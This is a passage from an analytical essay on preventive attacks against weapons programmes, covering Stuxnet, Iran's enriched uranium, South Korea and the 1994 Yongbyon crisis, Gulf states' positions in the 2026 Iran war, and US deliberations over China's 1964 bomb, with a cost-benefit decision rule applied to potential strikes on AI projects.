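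The location of Iran's enriched uranium is a bigger uncertainty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began, and says the agency cannot tell where it is now. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July 2025. The day before the attack, Iran had told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they planned to visit the next day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran in November 2026 of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites.

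After the strikes, Iran's programme was harder for outsiders to monitor, as Iraq's had been after 1981. It was also much smaller, at least at first. Nobody can know how fast Iran would have rebuilt if left alone, because the United States and Israel went to war with it again in February 2026.

### Compact targets and buried ones

Osirak and al-Kibar were each a single reactor above ground, and Israel needed only a handful of aircraft to destroy them. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and some of the most important were underground. Exposure raises b but does not change q, the chance that an attack works. Israel may have feared Iran's programme more than Iraq's or Syria's, but it could not destroy the underground site at Fordow.

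This was partly a result of the 1981 strike on Osirak. Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from it to scatter and hide their facilities, and that Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how. An easy strike on one programme can therefore make the next programme harder to stop, possibly for a different state.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators that even American weapons could not destroy the deepest parts of the Isfahan site, where Iran may have kept much of its enriched uranium. Strikes on an AI project could also leave part of it intact. A data centre is a compact target and hard to hide, but the owner of a trained model can keep copies of its files elsewhere.

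### Drawing in a larger ally

Netanyahu promised to "eliminate" a programme that Israel could not eliminate by itself. Davenport infers that he meant to pull the United States into the war. That plan would be rational if the first attack made it easier for the United States to join.

Suppose a rival's nuclear bomb would do 200 units of harm to the exposed state and 80 to its ally. If the exposed state attacks alone, it has a 20 per cent chance of success and suffers 60 units of harm, including retaliation. The attack would prevent only 40 units of harm on average, so the exposed state should hold back. If the ally follows with its own strikes, the chance of success rises to 70 per cent. The exposed state should therefore attack if it thinks the ally is more than 20 per cent likely to follow.

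The ally would not have started the war. Attacking alone would also work 70 per cent of the time, which is worth 56 to the ally, but it would lose 70 from the fighting. Once the exposed state has attacked, joining raises the chance of success by 50 points, which is worth 40 to the ally. The ally's loss from fighting may have fallen to 30, because the enemy has lost its air defences and is already firing its missiles at someone else. If so, the ally joins, and its expected loss is 54 (24 from the remaining danger and 30 from fighting), compared with 80 if nobody had attacked. Being drawn in can therefore benefit the larger state, unless the first attack provokes retaliation against it that outweighs the gain.

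The events of June 2025 fit this account. Israel had gained control of Iran's airspace before the American bombers arrived, and Iran was already using up its missiles on Israel. But the evidence for Netanyahu's motive is indirect. Killing scientists and wrecking Natanz may have been reason enough for Israel to attack even if the Americans had not joined, and Trump may have needed little persuading.

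In 1981 and 2007, Israel destroyed its targets and left nothing for the United States to finish. The 1981 strike surprised Washington, and the Reagan administration voted at the UN to condemn it. In 2007 Bush let the strike go ahead and kept quiet about it. The United States also decided for itself how far to get involved in 2025. It waited more than a week, bombed three sites in a single night, and announced a ceasefire as soon as Iran had carried out a limited retaliation.

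## The US-Israeli sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

The United States and Israel attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz with a computer program long before they bombed the site in 2025. Security researchers later named the program Stuxnet. It was the best-known part of a secret campaign that American officials called Olympic Games.

The fullest account, David Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), draws on 18 months of interviews with current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would be named. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) points to a Washington Post report from the same days that also cites officials, but Sanger and the Post may have spoken to some of the same people. Specialists who analysed the code could not tell who had written it. The evidence on motives and the division of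 labour therefore comes from unnamed officials, while the figures for broken centrifuges come mostly from international inspectors.

### An alternative to bombing

In 2006 President George W. Bush had few good ways to slow Iran, which had resumed enriching uranium at Natanz. European governments disagreed about how much sanctions would hurt their own economies, and Bush had little credibility after his false claims about Iraq's weapons. Vice-President Cheney urged him to consider air strikes. The administration reviewed them several times and concluded that they would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect.

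General James Cartwright had set up a small cyber unit in the command responsible for many of America's nuclear weapons. He and intelligence officials proposed attacking the computers that ran the centrifuges. Bush was sceptical but approved the plan. One participant told Sanger that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears".

According to the officials Sanger interviewed, the work began with a small program that mapped the plant's controls and sent the results to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying. The NSA and its Israeli counterpart, Unit 8200, then wrote the attack program together. The United States tested it on centrifuges that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, which were of the same Pakistani design as Iran's. Israel contributed programmers as good as the NSA's and detailed intelligence about how Natanz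 worked.

The plant had no internet connection, so the attackers needed spies and unwitting workers to carry the program in, at first on thumb drives. Sanger does not say which country recruited them. The Netherlands may also have helped. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, cites a Dutch press report that an agent of Dutch intelligence assisted the attack.

### What Washington gained by sharing the work

The United States brought Israel in partly for its skills and intelligence. Several officials told Sanger that another reason was to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. They thought Israel would hold back only if it believed the sabotage was working, and that only deep involvement in every part of the operation would convince it. President Obama, who took over Olympic Games in 2009, told aides that if it failed there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy. Israel might then attack and start a wider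 war.

In the decision rule, avoiding an Israeli strike is a private gain, g. A high chance that another state will act (w) is normally a reason to wait, but here preventing Israel from acting was one of Washington's aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying Iran's programme was worth 30 to the United States (qb) and that the total downside of sabotage, including any retaliation, was 25 (c + r). If Israel would never act alone, the United States goes ahead, because 30 is more than 25. If there is an even chance that Israel will bomb, the first term falls to 15, and the United States would rather wait. But suppose an Israeli strike would also do the United States 40 worth of harm, by starting a war near its troops in Iraq, and that sharing the sabotage would prevent the strike. Then g is half of 40, or 20. Adding this to 15 gives 35, which is more than 25, so the United States acts.

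In this example, the more likely Israel was to bomb, the more the United States was willing to pay for sabotage. This gave Israel some leverage, and a reason to sound readier to bomb than it was. In Olson's theory, the small members of a group get a large member to pay by doing too little themselves, whereas Israel could get the United States to pay by threatening to bomb.

The gain from avoiding a war counts as g because the United States had to take part in the sabotage to get it, even though other countries would also have been glad to avoid a war. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had much less to offer Israel in return for patience.

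The evidence for this motive comes from a few officials who spoke to a journalist, and the Americans among them had an interest in looking like the cautious partner. Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, but sharing the sabotage may have had little to do with the delay. Other possible reasons are sanctions, the 2015 nuclear deal and the difficulty of reaching Fordow.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

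A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas faster than sound to separate out the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction. Iran's model, the IR-1, often broke even without sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version of the Stuxnet program, apparently active by late 2007, that secretly closed valves in a third of the groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant.

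A later version changed the speed of the motors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) explain in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that it ordered the centrifuges to spin about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, which would take them close to the speed at which the rotor flies apart. About a month later it slowed them down. Meanwhile, the control room's readings showed everything working normally. According to officials cited by Sanger, the Iranians were mystified and fired people. They reportedly came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

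Iran probably lost about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Albright and colleagues worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports, which show a peak of 8,692 installed machines in November 2009. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that the inspectors' cameras at the plant's doors recorded workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment, and that two European diplomats with access to the files put the number of machines removed at 900 to 1,000.

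The officials Sanger cites also put the loss at nearly 1,000 machines, but they say 5,000 were spinning at the time and date the loss to the summer of 2010. The inspectors are more likely to be right about the date, because they were recording what left the plant as it happened.

Stuxnet may not have broken all of these machines. Officials close to the IAEA said up to a tenth of Iran's centrifuges might fail in a normal year, which would be about 430 in six months. If the thousand includes these ordinary failures, Stuxnet may account for little more than half of the total. The inspectors could not establish why the machines had failed, and Iran told them it was replacing idle ones that needed refurbishing. Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, so Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had built that section badly. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation,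 partly because poor workmanship would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing.

### Between two years' delay and none

According to Sanger, the Obama administration estimated internally that the sabotage delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Albright has estimated a delay of about a year, and a later Belfer Center article gives the same estimate. The political scientist Rebecca Slayton estimates less than three months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

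Barzashka mainly argues that Iran's enrichment kept growing. Its output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while it was losing centrifuges, and stayed up afterwards. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka as arguing that the attack was "of net benefit to Iran" if Iran wanted a bomb, because it taught the Iranians to protect their facilities and led other countries to believe that the programme was in trouble while it quietly advanced.

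Barzashka concedes that Iran might have produced even more without the attack, so rising output does not rule out a delay. Albright and Walrond (2011) report in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 5,000 in the spring of 2009 to under 4,000 by early 2010, and began to recover late that year. As a rough estimate, if a fifth of the machines were out of use for a year, Iran lost a fifth of a year's output, or about two and a half months' worth, which is close to Slayton's figure.

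The longer estimates make more sense if they include machines that Iran would otherwise have added. Natanz expanded steadily until November 2009, and President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had spoken of installing more than 50,000 centrifuges, but the number levelled off at around 8,000. A draft report by Albright's institute, which Warrick saw, drew a similar distinction, concluding that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

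Sanctions slowed the expansion as well, by leaving Iran short of a special steel. By 2011, Iran also needed 5,860 centrifuges to make as much enriched uranium as 4,820 would have made a year earlier. Albright and Walrond suggest that Stuxnet may have shortened the lives of machines it did not break, but poor manufacture and age could also explain the lower output. A delay of two or three months is therefore plausible if Stuxnet did most of the damage. Whether the delay was longer depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet, which nobody knows.

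### What the attack cost, and who could afford it

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton puts the attackers' spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions, but stresses that these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Intelligence was the biggest expense. Breaking into a computer is fairly cheap, but wrecking a particular machine requires knowing how its engineers run it. They rarely write all of that down, so attackers have to get the rest from people at the site.

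Even so, the attack may have been worth the money. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year. On that crude basis, a three-month delay was worth about $2.5 billion, which is several times what the attackers probably spent and more than the $1 billion that Cluley mentions as a possible but disputed cost.

The expense of the operation affects which other states could have carried it out. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Stuxnet supports the view that the internet helps strong states against weak ones, contrary to a common belief. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, Kello sees virtual weapons as widely affordable. Lindsay replies that Bush reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's programme, not including the people, equipment and experience that the NSA, the CIA and Mossad already had. The attack took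 years of preparation even though Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords still in use and some publicly known flaws left unfixed.

The cost of one more operation (c) is modest for a state that already has such agencies, but a state without them would have to build them first. One of Iran's smaller neighbours might have feared an Iranian bomb more than the United States did but had little to contribute. Few states could therefore have formed a k-group for this kind of attack. Lindsay and Slayton both wrote before AI models could find software flaws by themselves, so breaking in is probably cheaper now, though learning how a secret plant works may not be.

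Lindsay adds that cyberattacks are most attractive when the attacker can deter the victim from escalating. According to an article from the Belfer Center, the few known cases involve capable states attacking much weaker ones. The United States and Israel could both threaten Iran with far worse than a cyberattack, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the victim were a peer.

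### Sharing the burden of a secret

Secrecy kept retaliation low, at least at first, because Iran could not respond to an attack it had mistaken for bad engineering. After Stuxnet became public in 2010, Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and in mid-2012 Sanger found little evidence that Iran had begun to strike back. Late that year, hackers whom American intelligence linked to Iran began a series of attacks. A Cato Institute article discusses these attacks alongside Iran's possible desire for revenge. War on the Rocks cautions against confident claims about whether operations like Stuxnet provoke a backlash, because cause and effect are hard to establish.

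Lindsay points out that the attackers designed the malware to make enrichment less efficient rather than to cause a catastrophic breakdown, which the Iranians would have noticed at once. In the terms of the rule, they accepted a lower q, at least for stopping the enrichment programme outright, to keep r down.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who has contributed. NATO members can look up one another's budgets, but the two partners in Olympic Games did not always know what the other was doing. When Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and spread around the world, an American official told Obama that the Israelis had probably modified it, but said "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Vice-President Biden blamed Israel, but Sanger could not establish who had introduced the error that let it escape, so Biden may only have been shifting the blame.

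States outside the partnership could not know that anyone was protecting them, and Washington could not ask them to share the cost without revealing the operation. Some of them may also have done more than the public record shows. If the Dutch report is right, the Netherlands helped carry out Stuxnet and then looked like a free rider for years.

A secret attack is also hard to repeat once the victim has found it. After Stuxnet was discovered, security experts analysed it and published fixes, which Iran could use for free. Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and newer versions reached Natanz within weeks, but the Iranians now knew that someone was attacking their computers. Later saboteurs used other methods. An explosion damaged Natanz in 2020, and in April 2021 the plant lost power. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he thought the blackout was meant to destroy centrifuges, which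 can shake apart if they slow too abruptly.

States that rely on sabotage to delay a programme for a decade must keep finding and funding new ways to infiltrate it. If one partner starts to do less, the others may not be able to tell, and even if they can, they cannot complain publicly.

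## South Korea and the Gulf states: threatened neighbours that opposed strikes

A dangerous weapons programme usually threatens nearby countries most, so Walt's account of threat suggests that they should act first. Sometimes they try to prevent an attack instead. South Korea's former president said he had talked the United States out of bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, and in January 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that nobody could use their airspace to attack Iran. All three countries had good reason to fear their neighbour's programme, but they also expected to suffer if another country attacked it.

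### Yongbyon, 1994

In the spring of 1993 the IAEA accused North Korea of secretly trying to make plutonium for weapons. Talks made no progress, and the United States prepared to end the programme by force. *20 years later, commemorating a war averted* (Mosettig, 2014) draws on a conference of former officials to describe the options, which included an air strike on the Yongbyon nuclear complex and an invasion. The military build-up involved as many as 140,000 Americans in or around the peninsula. By the spring of 1994, Americans living in South Korea were quietly sending their children home, weeks before their final exams.

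General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, told President Clinton that a war would result in "one million killed and one trillion spent." His forecast did not break down the deaths by country, but many would have been South Koreans, since North Korean artillery near the border could hit Seoul.

Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president at the time, later claimed credit for preventing the strike. According to Fox News, he told a news conference that Clinton had phoned to say the United States was about to bomb Yongbyon. Kim said the two had argued, sometimes for more than 40 minutes. He finally warned that not one of South Korea's 650,000 soldiers would join the fight. He predicted that a strike would start an all-out war, turn Seoul into a "sea of fire" and kill or injure tens of millions of South Koreans. Luck's figure is easier to believe, because the country had only about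 45 million people. Kim also says in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (Na, 2009) that the United States would have gone ahead if he had not objected. A Cato Institute essay that draws on Kim's memoir credits him with possibly preventing a second Korean War.

American sources confirm the plan to strike but not Kim's argument with Clinton. Clinton said that the United States had drawn up plans to destroy the reactors and had told North Korea it would attack unless the programme ended, but BBC News noted that he did not mention a dispute with Kim. The Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has released records of several of their calls. The one from June 1994 took place on the 22nd, after former president Jimmy Carter had gone to North Korea and eased the crisis. It lasted 15 minutes, and both men welcomed North Korea's offer to freeze its programme. A call in October was longer, at 48 minutes,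 but in it Kim complained that the deal Clinton was negotiating asked too little of North Korea.

Some records may be missing, so this does not disprove Kim's story. But the story changed over time. At the news conference Kim described one American aircraft carrier and seven other warships off the North Korean coast, and in 2009 two carriers and 33 destroyers.

South Korea's fear of war is much better documented. The National Security Archive (2014) published a cable from April 1994 in which South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong-tae, told the American defence secretary, William Perry, that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out". Perry answered, "We will not initiate war," though he may not have counted a limited air strike as starting one. So Kim probably did oppose a strike, but he may have exaggerated his part in stopping it. Carter's trip gave Clinton an alternative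 to a strike, and Luck's forecast would have been a strong reason to take it even if Kim had said nothing.

South Korea's view also varied over time. Fuhrmann's list of attacks that states seriously considered includes one by South Korea on the same programme in 1991.

### When a neighbour opposes another state's strike

If another state strikes, a frontline state does not pay the direct cost, c, but it still bears some expected harm from retaliation, r, which the decision rule in the first section left out. In return, the strike removes the threat with probability q, which is worth qb. The frontline state is better off without the strike when

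r > qb

The state most threatened by a neighbour's AI project can still oppose a strike on it if the target would retaliate. Suppose a frontline state would lose 160 units if the project succeeded, and a strike has an even chance of stopping it. The strike would save the state 80 units on average, but retaliation would do it 90 units of harm, so it objects. A distant ally that would lose only 60 units from the project, and that the target cannot reach, gains 30 units on average from the same strike and favours it.

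A frontline state that opposes a strike would not necessarily support one if it were closer to the rival. If being closer doubled both the threat and the retaliation, the strike would be worth 160 to the state and the retaliation would do 180 in harm. The state would have twice as much to fear from the project, but it would object more strongly to the strike. To predict what a neighbour will do, we need to know whether proximity raises the threat more than it raises the retaliation.

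A neighbour may oppose a half-hearted attack but support a thorough one, because its position also depends on the chance of success. In the example, the frontline state would favour a strike that was more than about 56 per cent likely to work.

The harm r is an expected value, so it also depends on how likely the target is to retaliate. Kim assumed that bombing Yongbyon would start a war. But Syria did not retaliate after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. If North Korea had been only half as likely to retaliate as Kim thought, r in the example would fall to 45 and the strike would be worth having. Few South Korean presidents would want to take that risk, however, because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

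### What the Gulf monarchies said before the 2026 war

Saudi Arabia once urged the United States to attack Iran. According to a 2008 American diplomatic cable, published by WikiLeaks in 2010, the Saudi ambassador to Washington recalled King Abdullah's frequent appeals for an attack and his advice to "cut off the head of the snake". But even then, the Saudi foreign minister preferred tougher sanctions.

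The Gulf monarchies became more cautious after 2019. Chatham House's *Trump’s Gulf trip will bring fanfare and mega deals* (2025) reports that they championed President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and were disappointed the next year when he would not use force after Iran targeted ships in the Gulf and hit Saudi oil facilities. The UAE began to repair its relations with Tehran almost immediately, and Saudi Arabia gradually did the same. The monarchies could now expect more harm from a war, because they had learned that Iran could hit the Saudi oil industry and that the United States might not respond.

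When Trump threatened Iran in January 2026, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs Saudi Arabia, told Iran's president that nobody could use Saudi airspace or territory for military action against Iran. The UAE had made a similar declaration days earlier, according to The National (2026). Both countries hosted American troops, with more than 2,300 in Saudi Arabia and 5,000 at Al Dhafra Air Base in the UAE, according to eKantipur's *Saudi Arabia and UAE oppose Iran attack* (2026).

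The Saudis also objected in private, at least at first. American officials told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that in early January the Saudis were "practically begging" the United States not to bomb Iran. The crown prince's warning was one reason Trump delayed a strike. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February.

*America’s Arab allies privately urge America to finish the job in Iran* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that some American strikes then came from bases in the Gulf monarchies, although none of those countries joined the offensive. It does not name the bases, so Saudi Arabia and the UAE may have kept their promises while others allowed the flights, or the two may have dropped the ban once Iranian missiles began to land. Iran accused several Gulf states of letting the United States use their territory, while Gulf leaders insisted they had played no part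 in the war.

### What Iran's retaliation cost them

Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies even though they had refused to take part in the strikes. Salem and Anderson report in *Trump’s Gulf allies push to have their concerns addressed* that, according to Iranian officials, Iran had used most of its firepower against neighbouring Arab states. In the first four weeks, Iranian attacks killed more than 25 people across the Gulf and injured more than 200. Iran also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, costing its neighbours billions of dollars in exports.

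The table lists the American presence in five of the monarchies, what their officials privately wanted after a month of war, and some of the attacks and losses.

| State | American presence | Private position, late March 2026 | Attacks and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | More than 2,300 troops | Continue the war | Iranian attacks from the first day |
| UAE | About 5,000 troops at Al Dhafra | Continue, with a ground invasion | More than 2,300 missile and drone attacks in a month |
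| Kuwait | Ali Al Salem base | Continue, with a ground invasion | Drone attacks, most recently in November |
| Bahrain | The US Navy's Fifth Fleet | Continue, with a ground invasion | Amazon's data centres offline; three attacks in one week in November |
| Qatar | Al Udeid base | Diplomacy | Production of liquefied natural gas stopped |

Oman, the sixth Gulf monarchy, also preferred diplomacy. It did not sign the *Joint Statement by UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Jordan* (2026), which condemned Iran's attacks.

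The attacks have continued long past the first month. On 18 November, Kuwait and Bahrain were again countering Iranian drones and missiles, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen shot down a cruise missile that Iran's Houthi allies had fired towards Riyadh (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*).

In early March, Iranian drones also hit several Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain region was still offline, and the company had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. A few drones can therefore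 disable a data centre for months, but they cannot destroy files copied elsewhere.

The damage may also hold back the region's AI plans. The UAE had spent years persuading Washington to sell it advanced chips, and had announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex with OpenAI as the first tenant. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September. The delay may have other causes, but a state that hosts another country's AI infrastructure now has to consider that it could become a target in that country's wars, including a war over AI.

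### From opposing the war to prolonging it

Gulf governments lobbied hard against the war before it began, but by the end of March officials from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain were privately urging Trump to keep fighting. One Gulf diplomat told Madhani and colleagues that the UAE was pushing for a ground invasion and that Kuwait and Bahrain also favoured one.

The same rule can explain both positions in this apparent reversal. Before the war, a Gulf state had to weigh all the harm from retaliation against all the benefit of a successful attack. After a month, it had already suffered much of that harm and could not undo it, so it only had to weigh the further harm from continuing against how much continuing would raise the chance of success.

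In the earlier example, suppose that 60 of the 90 units of retaliation have already happened and the other 30 will follow only if the war continues. If the war stops now, there is a 20 per cent chance that it has done enough to remove the threat. If it continues, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Those extra 30 percentage points are worth 48 to the frontline state (0.3 × 160). After subtracting the 30 units of further retaliation, the state is 18 better off if the war continues, even though it would have been 10 better off if the war had never started.

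A half-finished war might also leave Iran more dangerous. Gulf officials feared that the Iranian government would survive intact, control the Strait of Hormuz and be able to hit their energy plants at will. A senior Saudi official still told Salem and Anderson that the kingdom supported a peaceful resolution.

Saudi Arabia's position changed again in the summer. In late July it joined the United States in striking Iranian-backed militias in Iraq after drone attacks on the kingdom. PBS described these as the first joint strikes the two countries had publicly announced. That same week, the Saudi defence minister told Vice-President Vance that the kingdom favoured de-escalation with Iran. Axios reported that on 1 August the crown prince urged Trump not to launch massive new strikes on Iranian energy targets. Iran had threatened to respond to such strikes by attacking energy facilities in Israel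 and the Gulf.

The planned strikes would have brought a new kind of retaliation, so past losses were no reason to accept them. In the example, raising the chance of success by another ten percentage points would be worth 16 to the state. If the strikes did that but caused 40 in damage to its oil industry, the state should object, even though in March it had wanted the war to continue. The strikes on the militias mattered less, because those groups were already attacking Saudi Arabia.

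### Public objections and private consent

A government's public opposition to a strike may be insincere. A frontline state that wants the strike still has reason to condemn it, in the hope that the target will retaliate elsewhere. In the example, the state opposes the strike when retaliation is 90. If publicly refusing to take part would reduce retaliation to 60, the state would gain 20 from the strike, so the refusal might be what makes private consent worthwhile.

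Several reports suggest that Saudi Arabia privately encouraged the United States to attack Iran in early 2026. The crown prince promised to keep Saudi airspace closed, but days later, on 30 January, his brother, the defence minister, told a private meeting in Washington that if Trump did not attack, "it will only embolden the regime". *Push from Saudis, Israel helped move Trump to attack Iran* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites four unnamed people who said that the crown prince privately called Trump several times in the month before the war to argue for an attack.

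This evidence is weaker than it looks. All Israel News cites a source who said the crown prince had promised to support whatever Trump decided, whether war or a deal. Axios suggested the Saudis may have concluded that Trump would attack anyway and not wanted to be seen opposing him. If a strike is coming anyway, a frontline state gains nothing by objecting and may lose its protector's goodwill. The unnamed people may also have had their own reasons for saying that Saudi Arabia had asked for the attack.

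Private objections are better evidence of real opposition than public ones, because a government does not make them to placate the target. The Saudis reportedly pleaded in private against an attack in early January and again in August. So they probably opposed the war at first and later supported it, or at least stopped resisting. Hidden consent may explain Saudi conduct in February 2026, but not over the whole year.

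Public disavowals also achieved little. Middle East Eye observed that the Gulf monarchs had hoped better relations with Iran would earn them goodwill if the United States or Israel attacked it, but Iran attacked the Gulf states anyway. Other frontline states may conclude that staying out of an attack will not spare them retaliation if they host the attacker's forces.

Kim may have overstated his opposition, since he described it years after the crisis, when the strike had not happened and claiming to have resisted it could only help him. His reported threat to withhold South Korean troops would be stronger evidence, because it risked a rift with the ally that protected his country, but his own account is the only source for it.

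### How much a neighbour can do to stop a strike

A frontline state can make an attack harder by refusing troops, bases or airspace. If Kim did threaten to keep South Korea's army out of a war, the United States would have had to plan to fight without its main partner. The Gulf monarchies' refusals had less effect. They may have helped to delay the attack on Iran by several weeks, but the United States had enough forces to carry it out.

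If the attacker ignores the losses of other threatened states, there can be more strikes than the threatened states would choose as a group. Suppose a distant attacker gains 60 from a strike and loses 50, for a net gain of 10, while two frontline states like the one in the example each have a net loss of 10. The three states together lose 10, but the strike goes ahead. Olson's theory predicts too little of a public good because the state that provides it cannot charge those who benefit. Here the attacker doesn't have to compensate everyone it harms, so there can be too many strikes.

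The attacker could win over threatened neighbours by protecting them. If it spent 5 on air defences that cut the harm from retaliation against one frontline state from 90 to 70, that state would gain 10 from the strike and stop objecting. But the state would have to trust the attacker to keep supplying the defences once war began. The Gulf states have reason to doubt this. When they ran low on interceptor missiles, the United States was also short of them and reportedly "stonewalled" their requests.

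The war has already reduced their trust in the United States. Firas Maksad of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that American allies in the Gulf felt "unnecessarily entangled" in the war, although a Western diplomat there saw no significant change in attitudes towards the United States. By September, Gulf leaders feared both being drawn deeper into the war and losing American protection, according to *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026). Around the start of December, Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence pact with each other, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

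## Why the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme in 1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials had watched the programme for years and discussed bombing it, sabotaging it and helping Taiwan to raid it. The United States was far richer than China and had thousands of nuclear weapons. If the strongest state reliably acts to stop a future great power, we would expect the United States to have acted against China's programme.

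*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace the debate over attacking China's nuclear programme. The documents show that the Pentagon drew up attack plans and that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, approached the Soviet Union about joint action. Yet in 1988 Bundy dismissed the debate as "talk, not serious planning or real intent."

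### Kennedy's search for a partner

One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Bundy told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted the United States to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme.

Kennedy seems to have considered involving the Soviet Union in an attack. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered him thinking aloud about an anonymous aircraft destroying the Chinese sites: "maybe we could do it, or maybe the Soviet Union could do it". The Soviet Union had helped China start its programme, but the two countries had since fallen out. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960, far too late to halt the work, according to Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction*.

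The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also saw military advantages in Soviet help. In April 1963 they listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda and blockades to air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. They warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone, but thought Soviet cooperation in an air strike could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". China and the Soviet Union still had a mutual defence treaty, so the Soviet Union might join the retaliation if it did not join the attack. A Soviet partner would therefore have shared the costs and reduced the total harm from retaliation (r in the decision rule).

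The idea of an attack kept coming up in the White House. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, for a meeting on 21 June 1963. The entry includes a passage on an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban and instructed him to explore the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against the Chinese programme. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing.

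Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that the bomb would make China "more restrained", and that countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest.

Kennedy had considered offering the Soviet government something in return for its help. The Soviets strongly objected to the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear missiles that would have given West Germany a say in their use. Before Harriman left, Kennedy suggested giving up the plan, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that America's allies were too deeply involved. Soviet help would thus have required a concession that the American government could not agree to make.

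### Bombers, saboteurs and Taiwan

American officials then looked at ways to act without the Soviet Union. On 31 July 1963 a Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs to plan an air attack with conventional bombs. Their plan, ready in December, needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

Taiwan offered to take some of the risk. Its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949 and still hoped to retake it. In September 1963 his son, General Chiang Ching-kuo, asked Bundy for transport and technical help with a commando raid. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that he had approved in 1961. The two governments set up a group to study the raid.

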